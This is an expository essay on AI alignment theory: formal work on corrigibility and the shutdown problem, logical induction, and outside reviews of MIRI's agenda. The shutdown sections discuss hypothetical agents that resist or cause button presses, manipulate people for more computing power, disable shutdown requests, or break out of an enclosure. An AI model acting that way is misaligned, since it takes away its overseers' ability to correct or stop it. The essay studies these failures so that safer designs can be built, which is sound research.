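Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. So the person does at least as well as if the agent had always stopped, and caution means that always stopping is at least neutral for the person.

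The definition is exact, but Carey and Everitt point out that it permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, and they might still be better off leaving it on. The 2015 definition rules out even attempted manipulation, and Carey and Everitt think that formalising it directly would probably require a formal account of intent. They also give an algorithm that is certain to produce a shutdown-instructable agent if one exists, but it requires the person's true utility function, and someone who could write that down would have much less need for a shutdown button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the agent shuts down eventually, and acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while.

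### Thornley's theorems and the ban on seeking shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduces the five requirements to three: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause anyone pressing it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had studied agents that maximize a utility function. Thornley asks more generally which preferences lead an agent to interfere with the button.

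The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it predicts its own later choices and that it doesn't care about interference with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The Third Theorem implies that a patient agent will accept losses now to control the button later, and that the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

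Thornley treats the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and compares outcomes only when the runs are equally long. This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever one offers an extra penny a year, while someone who can't rank them will probably not be swayed by a penny. Likewise, an agent that can't rank being on against being off should be harder to push toward either one than an agent that utility indifference has made exactly indifferent.

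Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent can forgo large gains. If it can collect one coin in a short run or a thousand in a longer one, it will still choose the length at random. Thorstad also doubts that the First Theorem shows much about disasters, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. The comparison is fair if the agent cares about people roughly as much as the dog does. Thornley wants a button because the agent might not care that much, and an agent with Carey's sign error would draw the wrong conclusion from the request.

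Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, goes further and makes shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent is kept in a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch just outside, and a much stronger enclosure surrounds both. An agent too weak to escape does useful work as its second-best option. One that becomes dangerously capable breaks out of the weak enclosure and switches itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that wants to shut down may cause harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) made a similar proposal in *Shutdown seeking AI* and think this problem is not so serious. Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight". One of his worries is that the agent might first create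 other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

### Proofs of corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that provably meets all five of the 2015 requirements. Nayebi first shows that no single reward function can produce such an agent in every environment where the agent can rewire its own reward and some catastrophes earn high reward. The proposed agent therefore adds up five scores with very different weights. In descending order of weight, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task.

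Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting scores 2 more than acting. After weighting, the other four scores can favor acting by at most $0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.8$ in total, so the agent always waits. Unlike the result for the off-switch game, this holds even when the person is unreliable. But the proof is easy because the agent's largest reward is for deferring. Carey remarked, about a different scheme, that there is much less point in making an agent autonomous if it defers whenever someone could shut it down.

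Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to imperfectly learned scores, but only under very restrictive assumptions. An agent that cares about later rounds might accept a safety penalty now for a gain later. To rule this out, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to the same reward now, and $B$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is smaller than the smallest of those weights, and therefore below $B/4$. The assumption can then hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so the agent must be extremely impatient. Thornley's Third Theorem gives a reason to expect difficulty here. Nayebi also meets the requirement about successors by stipulating that every agent these agents create inherits the same five scores. If an attacker changes the scores, no general procedure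 can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also put shutdown above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises their result, the utility gap that keeps the machine from evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than any utility from the task.

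*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need such a ranking. Imagine a robot that can walk straight to a target, past a spot where it may receive a shutdown request. Going straight there and refusing any request is worth 10. Taking a detour to disable the requests is worth 9, and going straight there and accepting requests is worth only 5. If refusals were forbidden, the robot would take the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Hudson instead allows refusals, and rewards each route by what it *would* be worth if the robot refused, plus a small bonus, such as 0.1, for accepting. The direct route with acceptance now scores 10.1 and the detour with acceptance scores 9.1, so the robot goes straight there and accepts requests, as its designers want. It gets its reward when it chooses an action, before anything happens, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal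 for later.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance. The coin no longer causes trouble, because a robot that values its options as if it will refuse shutdown gains nothing from an arm that presses the button. The basic method still fails with the machinery, because the reward is calculated as if the robot will refuse, which leads the robot to save the 0.01. Hudson deals with successors in a separate extension. The method also doesn't discourage a way of blocking requests that leaves the robot no worse off, so designers have to make sure that every way of blocking them leaves it somewhat worse off.

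| Formal version | What it achieves | What it leaves out of the 2015 idea |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent obeys the button and pays nothing just to change the chance of a press | Obedient successors; some incentives to cause or prevent a press remain |
| Causal indifference | The agent prepares for shutdown without trying to influence the decision | Keeping people informed |
| Off-switch game | An uncertain robot gains by deferring to a rational person | Correcting mistakes in how the robot learns what people want |
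| Shutdown instructability | The agent does no harm on average | Manipulation unrelated to shutdown; the agent's intentions |
| Thornley's three clauses | Theorems on which preferences lead to interference with the button | Repairs, corrections other than shutdown, successors |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | The agent always waits for approval | Much of the agent's autonomy; successors obey by stipulation |
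| Corrigibility transformation | Nearly any goal has a version that accepts changes | Successors, without the extension; free ways to block requests |

### One question or several?

Church, Gödel and Turing started from different ideas of a mechanical procedure, but their definitions turned out to describe the same functions. The formal versions of corrigibility, by contrast, disagree even about simple cases. If the toddler gets hold of an off switch, the car must stop under the 2015 requirements, but in the off-switch game a car that is sure what its job is should drive on. Thornley forbids an agent to seek shutdown, Thorstad allows it and Conitzer makes shutdown the main goal. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the 2015 requirements for a single round and still do harm on average, which a shutdown-instructable agent cannot do.

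The original question was probably more than one question, because "corrigibility" seems to cover at least two aims, much as "confirms" covered two concepts before Carnap separated them. One aim is a safety device that works even when the agent's goals are wrong. The other is an agent whose goals are good enough that it welcomes correction as information. Soares and colleagues wanted both, since they asked for a system that obeys a button and hoped it would somehow understand that it may be flawed. Carey's example of a sign error shows that an agent can be uncertain in this way and still ignore the button. Much of the disagreement between Thornley and Thorstad is about which aim the button should serve.

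Still, the formal work has made progress. Researchers found exact failures in utility indifference, and later methods repaired some of them. The 2015 list of requirements has also been a common standard. Carey matched each counterexample to the requirement it breaks, and Nayebi and Hudson specify which requirements their proposals meet. People at Berkeley, Oxford, DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon and Toronto have worked on the shutdown problem, so it does well on the test of whether outsiders can contribute. The problem's terms and its test for an answer are also exact once someone chooses a version.

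Corrigibility as a whole is not yet sharp. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, and several of the proofs take the hardest concepts, including shutdown, as given. Soares and colleagues assumed a utility function that rewards shutdown, and admitted that this was unrealistic. Shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of the cranes at once, but if it first took down everything it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for days.

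## What did clarifying logical uncertainty produce?

Clarifying logical uncertainty produced a definition of good reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, and a theorem that a computer program can meet that definition. In a report MIRI released in January 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed. Twenty months later, their colleagues published at least part of one. Of all the confusions in the 2014 agenda, logical uncertainty provides the best evidence that clarifying a question can itself be the research.

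### Why probability theory doesn't help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when one knows its program. The output may depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which one hasn't calculated. Probability theory deals well with the coin toss but not with the digit, because it assumes that one has already worked out everything that can be settled just by thinking.

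The trouble comes from the basic law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of B. If B is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of zero. The law therefore rules out the sensible answer, which is about 10%. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

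The obvious repair of applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B doesn't settle what to believe before the proof. A programmer choosing between two sorting methods may know that one is usually faster. Running both on the data would show which is faster this time, but the point of choosing is to avoid running both. The programmer's knowledge is clearly relevant, but probability theory gives no rule for using it.

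### From a list of wishes to two tests

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". People instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The 2016 paper collects seventeen of them, many from philosophers and statisticians with no connection to MIRI. For example, the reasoner's probabilities should be computable, obey the laws of probability after unlimited thinking, and come close to obeying them before then. A reasoner with no better information should base its probability for a statement on how often similar statements are true.

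No reasoner can have all seventeen. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that someone who sees more and more cases of a general claim should approach certainty that it always holds. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that if probabilities over arithmetic obey the usual laws and Gaifman's condition, every true statement gets probability 1 and every false one 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it or even approach it in the limit.

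One attractive early proposal, published by Marcus Hutter and three colleagues in 2013, failed for this kind of reason. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no program can approximate the probabilities it assigns. Demski's own 2012 proposal was computable and obeyed the laws of probability in the limit, but that is a weak requirement. A reasoner can meet it while being 100% sure that a program will output 0 and also 100% sure that it will output 1, as long as it corrects itself after running the program.

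Garrabrant had begun with a proposal of his own, as he recounts in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. The method was to repeatedly find sets of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but didn't, and adjust those probabilities. He and Demski dropped it in 2014, when they found that some observations could drastically lower a probability that they apparently should not have lowered.

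Later that year Garrabrant set a narrower goal, which he called the Benford test. An algorithm is given a sequence of numbers that are easy to describe but far too large to write out, and must assign a probability that each one begins with a 1. In many such sequences about 30% of the numbers do (Benford's law). The algorithm passes if its probabilities approach the right frequency whenever the answers look random to every sufficiently fast program. Garrabrant's group failed repeatedly for about six months. The group's first algorithm to pass, in March 2015, was "really hacky and ugly", and its probability for a single statement might never settle on a value.

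He now had one algorithm that handled frequencies and another, Demski's, that behaved well in the limit. In July 2015 he defined a stronger version of the second property, inductive coherence. Suppose it is easy to generate pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number". An inductively coherent reasoner eventually gives each new pair probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if it can't yet run the programs. Fallenstein found that a modified version of Demski's algorithm does this.

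MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a post from spring 2016, announced that each property could now be achieved alone, by methods that didn't seem to help with the other. It left open whether one algorithm could have both. By Garrabrant's account, he had already realized in February, while walking to work, that both properties were special cases of a single condition about gambling. That day he and Jessica Taylor proved that an algorithm could satisfy the condition. The group then spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time was unsure whether to make it public.

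### A market in mathematical statements

The condition is a weaker version of an old idea. In the 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. The argument is too strong for people with limited time to think, because a bookmaker can set up a Dutch book merely by knowing a theorem that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask only that nobody can make unlimited money by a method that is reasonably quick to carry out. Their logical induction criterion has five parts:

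1. Each mathematical statement is like a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are prices, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day.
2. A slow "deductive process" releases theorems. On day $n$ it might have released everything with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
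3. A trader is a program that looks at the day and the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day $n$ is at most some fixed polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. Its orders must change gradually as prices change.
4. Every day, one works out the trader's wealth in each "plausible world", meaning each way of making statements true or false that fits the theorems released so far. (The fit has to hold only for "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check.)
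5. The trader exploits the market if there is a limit to its losses and none to its gains, across all days and all plausible worlds.

A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor. In symbols, if $T_i$ is what the trader buys and sells on day $i$ and $W(\dots)$ is the value of its holdings in world $W$, exploitation means that the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

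has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose each day the market lists a new statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7", about a digit that will take years to compute. The market prices each statement at 5 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that digit, and then buys another. If the digits behave as if random, one share in ten pays $1. After 1,000 purchases the trader has spent $50 and collected about $100, and the profit keeps growing. Bad luck can put the trader behind for a while, but only by a limited amount, because a tenth of the shares pay in the long run. The trader therefore exploits the market.

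The trader has to wait for each result. If it bought a share every day regardless, it might hold 1,000 unsettled shares, and in one plausible world all of them would be worthless. It would be $50 down in that world and further down the next day, so its possible losses would have no limit.

If the market charges 15 cents instead, a trader can sell shares and make an average of 5 cents on each one. Only prices that approach 10 cents keep traders from profiting by either buying or selling. This assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely to be 7s. If such a method exists, a trader can use it, and the prices have to reflect it. Once a digit becomes known, the price of the statement about it moves from near 10 cents to $1 or zero.

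### How a program sets the prices

It isn't obvious that safe prices exist. The statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents, so they should sell it. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Orders therefore have to change gradually with the price, so that a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

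The algorithm uses the same idea for all statements at once. Suppose there is a single trader. Start with any prices, raise the price of whatever the trader would buy, and lower the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and $1. Because the orders change gradually, a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer's guarantees that some set of prices stays exactly where it is under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches for prices so close to these that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain is then always less than

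$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1.$$

The algorithm handles all efficient traders at once by merging them into one firm. It adds one trader each day from a list of them all, limits what each can lose, and gives smaller weights to those further down the list. If one of these traders exploited the market, the firm's gains from it would grow without limit, while all the others together could lose at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

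### What follows from the criterion

Most of the other proofs show that if prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could profit from the flaw. For instance, the price of every statement eventually settles down. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time.

A more impressive result concerns a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. One can prove each case by running the program, but this may take longer and longer. Even so, the price on day $n$ of "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as $n$ grows, and day $n$ may come long before the program finishes. The sum of the separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 also approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without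 proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before proving it.

The price of the *general* statement about this program never approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of any statement without a proof or a disproof ends up strictly between $0 and $1. Their algorithm therefore lacks Gaifman's property, which was unavoidable.

Logical inductors also form accurate beliefs about their own prices and, in most cases, trust their future prices more than their present ones. Systems that rely on formal proof can't have strong forms of self-trust. The algorithm has twelve of the seventeen properties, although the group designed it to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient traders. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real. It would be stronger if the group hadn't also compiled the list, but they took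 most of the properties from decades-old literature.

### Guarantees without a date

The logical induction criterion constrains prices only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can take a logical inductor, replace all its prices on day 23 with zero, and still have a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't rule out any price on any particular day.

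No program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose one could calculate, for any statement and any level below $1, a day after which the price stays above that level if the statement is a theorem. We could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for higher and higher levels, whether the price is ever at or below the level after the calculated day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But no procedure can decide what is provable in arithmetic, so the program can't exist.

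Mercier and colleagues make a related complaint about probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. Nobody can tell how close the program has come, so in their words "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also use methods with long-run guarantees, but they usually know something about how fast those methods improve. Logical induction guarantees more than convergence in the limit, because its prices eventually become accurate before proofs are found, but the theory doesn't specify when this begins.

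The algorithm finds its prices by trying one set after another, and its inventors call its running time "abysmal". Users can't direct it to concentrate on a particular question, and it has no guarantee about counterlogicals. Its inventors never meant it for practical use, and they compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, another theoretical ideal. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), still calls the algorithm a "partial solution".

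These limits also affect its fidelity. *Logical Induction* opens with Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers. After the proof, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and they ask how much more was justified. Their criterion doesn't determine the answer, since two logical inductors can assign the conjecture completely different probabilities on the day after Zhang's proof.

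### Work that builds on it

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats the logical inductor as a model of a reasoner with limited computing power, and suggests improving it as a step towards a general theory of such reasoners. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses decisions, which the 2016 paper left out. Its agent faces a series of choices, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis specifies which option to take and what reward the agent will get for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that prove reliable about rewards. The paper also proves which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play against each other.

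*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses agents that can read each other's programs. An existing design, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Within a fixed time, it either finds a proof or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and adjust it while the search for a proof continues.

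*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) is closer to engineering. It uses bettors with limited abilities to train language models, and names logical induction as a forerunner. Others had already measured how inconsistent a language model's probabilities are by calculating how much a bettor could be certain to win from them. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wondered whether a market with only very simple traders and approximate methods for finding prices would work well in practice. Training against limited bettors is a different experiment, but it tries a similar idea on systems that people use.

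### Why this problem gave way

Logical uncertainty had several advantages over the other items on the agenda. One was that people agreed about many particular cases before they had a theory. Almost anyone would assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, and would object to someone who is sure of two contradictory statements. Researchers disagree about corrigibility even in cases like whether a self-driving car should stop when a toddler presses the off switch.

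Garrabrant could also turn the agreed cases into tests that a proposal either passed or failed. He spent months failing the Benford test and learned something from each failure. He could also build on the neighbouring field of probability theory, which already had a famous argument from betting. Ian Hacking had called for a weaker version of it in 1967. Garrabrant thinks the argument was somewhere between "very" and "crucially" important to his discovery. He was also lucky that Demski, whom he knew only as a clever person at a local meet-up, turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem in the same way.

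The question "What should a limited reasoner believe about an unproved statement?" was ill-posed in its original form. Its terms weren't fixed, because nobody had said what "should" required, and the researchers investigating it said there was no agreed test for an answer. It did better on the remaining criterion, whether people could work on it without MIRI's intuitions, since philosophers and statisticians had done so for decades.

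The question became sharp in stages, most of them before the final answer. The Benford test was fairly sharp by 2014, inductive coherence was exact by 2015, and the task of combining the two kinds of good behaviour was then clear enough for Garrabrant to work on it for about ten months. Only the last step fits the idea that an answer can create its own question. The question "Is there a market that no efficient trader can exploit?" arose the day Garrabrant thought of the condition, and he and Taylor had essentially answered it by that evening. Finding the right condition was much harder than proving that something satisfies it, as one would expect if most of the work was clarification.

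The criterion is less clearly the right answer than Turing's definition was, because it depends on which traders one allows. If traders must run in time proportional to $n$, more markets count as logical inductors, including some that miss patterns slower traders would find. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient. The theorem settles a sharp question that nobody could have asked in 2013, but the broader question of what to believe today about an unproved statement is still open.

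## What did outside reviewers object to in the agent foundations agenda?

Outside reviewers mostly objected that the agenda was unlikely to help with the AI systems people were going to build. Few complained that its problems were ill-posed. The fullest assessment dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy found the work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and its research often fell between subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

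### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous eighteen months it considered noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. One of the five was still confidential, but MIRI soon published it as logical induction.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.) Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. He and Christiano reviewed the confidential result after hearing it in person. The staff and advisors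 then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. All of today's leading systems use deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, so this condition now looks likely to be met.

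Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but recommended $500,000 instead. It recommended a grant at all partly because it doubted its own verdict, since Christiano had thought about these topics the longest of the advisors and tended to be the most optimistic. Although it thought little of MIRI's recent theorems, it also wanted to reward MIRI for its help in "publicizing and sharpening" the problem of aligning AI with human values, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001.

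### MIRI's forecast

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares (2016) had estimated beforehand that external reviewers had an 8% to 25% chance of rating a paper "good", depending on the paper, and he published these estimates in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

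If MIRI was right, an unimpressed review is hardly evidence either way, which leaves a funder with very little to go on. The forecast also fits one paper badly. Soares gave a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar a 10% chance of a good external verdict, but it was the notable exception to the lukewarm reviews. Its external reviewer called it exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. That reviewer needed no long discussion with MIRI, probably because the paper belonged to an established field, building computer systems that check proofs.

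The papers on logical uncertainty had no such home. Soares says that choosing which gaps in a theory to investigate depends heavily on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind "inchoate mathematical intuitions" is very hard to pass on. This is close to an admission that the choice of problems failed one of the tests of sharpness, since outsiders couldn't judge it without MIRI's intuitions.

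### Objections about relevance

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows what the reviewers disliked. Even the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar met with doubts about its relevance. It addresses the problem that Löb's theorem creates for an agent's trust in its successor. In this problem, a program should install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, and the new version should be able to do the same. Fallenstein and Kumar showed how to build a chain of such versions to any fixed length inside a real proof-checking system, using stronger assumptions about infinite sets for longer chains.

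One of Open Philanthropy's advisors liked the example behind this, a fairly sharp problem about an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. But the advisor doubted that practical AI systems would run into this problem, because such systems would probably judge their own reliability from experience, as people do. Another advisor expected future systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. Soares agreed about the rules of thumb, but argued that they will probably fail if they approximate a method that fails.

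The paper on inductive coherence drew similar objections. An advisor pointed out that an inductively coherent reasoner could still be dangerous when it has limited time, because it can be certain of something it hasn't proved and still count as coherent, as long as it would correct this later. A reasoner that misses many patterns could be safe if it knows how unsure it should be. The advisor preferred research like that on Q-learning, a standard way to train AI systems by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and had fixed this with a modified version that also performed better. Soares thought this was good research too, but expected others to do it without MIRI.

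An external reviewer noted that the inductive coherence algorithm takes double-exponential time, growing roughly like $2^{2^n}$, which is more than four billion steps at $n = 5$. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The earlier ideals of reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so he considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress, mainly because it was computable.

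These objections don't suggest that the problems were unclear, because a critic can understand exactly what a theorem establishes and still think that nobody building AI will need it.

### Objections to how the problems were posed

A smaller number of remarks concern how MIRI had posed its problems. The same external reviewer of the inductive coherence paper asked why the paper's conditions were the "right" ones. One condition concerns infinite lists of statements in which each implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason why a decision-maker should care about such lists. The condition is exact, so the objection is to its fidelity. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

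The third paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, attracted more criticism of this kind. It is about a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and learns each result only after a delay, which may grow without limit. If the forecaster makes one prediction a day and the delays are 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on, only nine results will have arrived by day 1,000. One external reviewer called this setup "far too general" to be useful in theory or practice, and found a definition ambiguous because it didn't specify which of several possible sequences to use. Soares said he agreed with nearly all of this review.

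The other external reviewer, who knew the literature on delayed feedback well and had read the paper closely, couldn't work out which task the forecaster was meant to perform. If all the computations are of one type, the forecaster will eventually have enough results to learn from, and the delays hardly matter. If there are several types, the forecaster should be told which type it is facing, but the setup doesn't provide this. Soares replied that MIRI had in mind a forecaster that faces *all* computer programs and learns to predict whichever ones are predictable, and he conceded that this was a weird setup.

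One of Open Philanthropy's advisors was also unsure which obstacle to safe AI the paper was supposed to address, and had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. One guess was that self-modifying systems would eventually adopt a good theory of reasoning anyway, so it would be safer to start with one. Soares found this scenario plausible, but it wasn't one of his main concerns. He gave other reasons, mainly that people can't make a very capable system safe enough without a solid understanding of how it reasons.

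The reviews are therefore weak evidence that the agenda was well posed. The review form had no direct question about whether a problem was well posed. It did have a question for external reviewers about how much a paper clarified the standards for good reasoning when one can't work out everything that follows from what one knows. The four who reviewed the papers on inductive coherence and delayed feedback saw little progress on this. MIRI also valued progress in stating problems. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the main benefit of such work comes from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". His example was utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky thought it was still a big advance on joking that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch.

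### Dewey's attempt to reconstruct the case

In 2017 Dewey explained what he made of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of the agenda that covers world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter agents. He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without crisply stated reasons for it. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the case, but these didn't seem to capture MIRI's views. He fell back on a simple argument:

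1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many possible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Designers therefore need to understand what they are doing, and such an account is the place to start.

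Dewey agreed that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that some mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying. But he doubted that the research would produce an account that fits real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design an AI system, and AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor seemed to be examples of such theories going unused. If the research matured and little other alignment work was done, he thought it had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after taking other research into account. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

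Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the research, and he counted that against it too. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style could fully explain the lack of interest, because researchers at Berkeley had taken up other MIRI topics, including corrigibility. But his evidence was mixed, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had embraced it. He blamed that on social dynamics and poor communication.

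A 10% chance of significantly helping with a problem this serious could still justify a lot of research. Dewey wanted to fund some of it, partly because hardly anyone else would, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size.

### Four accounts of how the research would help

Five years later, people still disagreed about what the research was meant to achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that the way it would help with alignment "has been vague", and separated four accounts:

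- *Incidental utility.* The research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety. It needn't be the most important research to do.
- *Deconfusion.* Nobody can align advanced AI while this confused about agents, and becoming less confused will help even if no precise theory emerges.
- *Precise specification.* The research will produce a theory exact enough to build an aligned system from the ground up.
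- *Prediction.* The research will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict the AI system $x$ well enough. Precise specification requires a theory that makes $\exists x\,P(x)$ true, so one suitable system is enough. Prediction requires $\forall x\,P(x)$, which is far more demanding.

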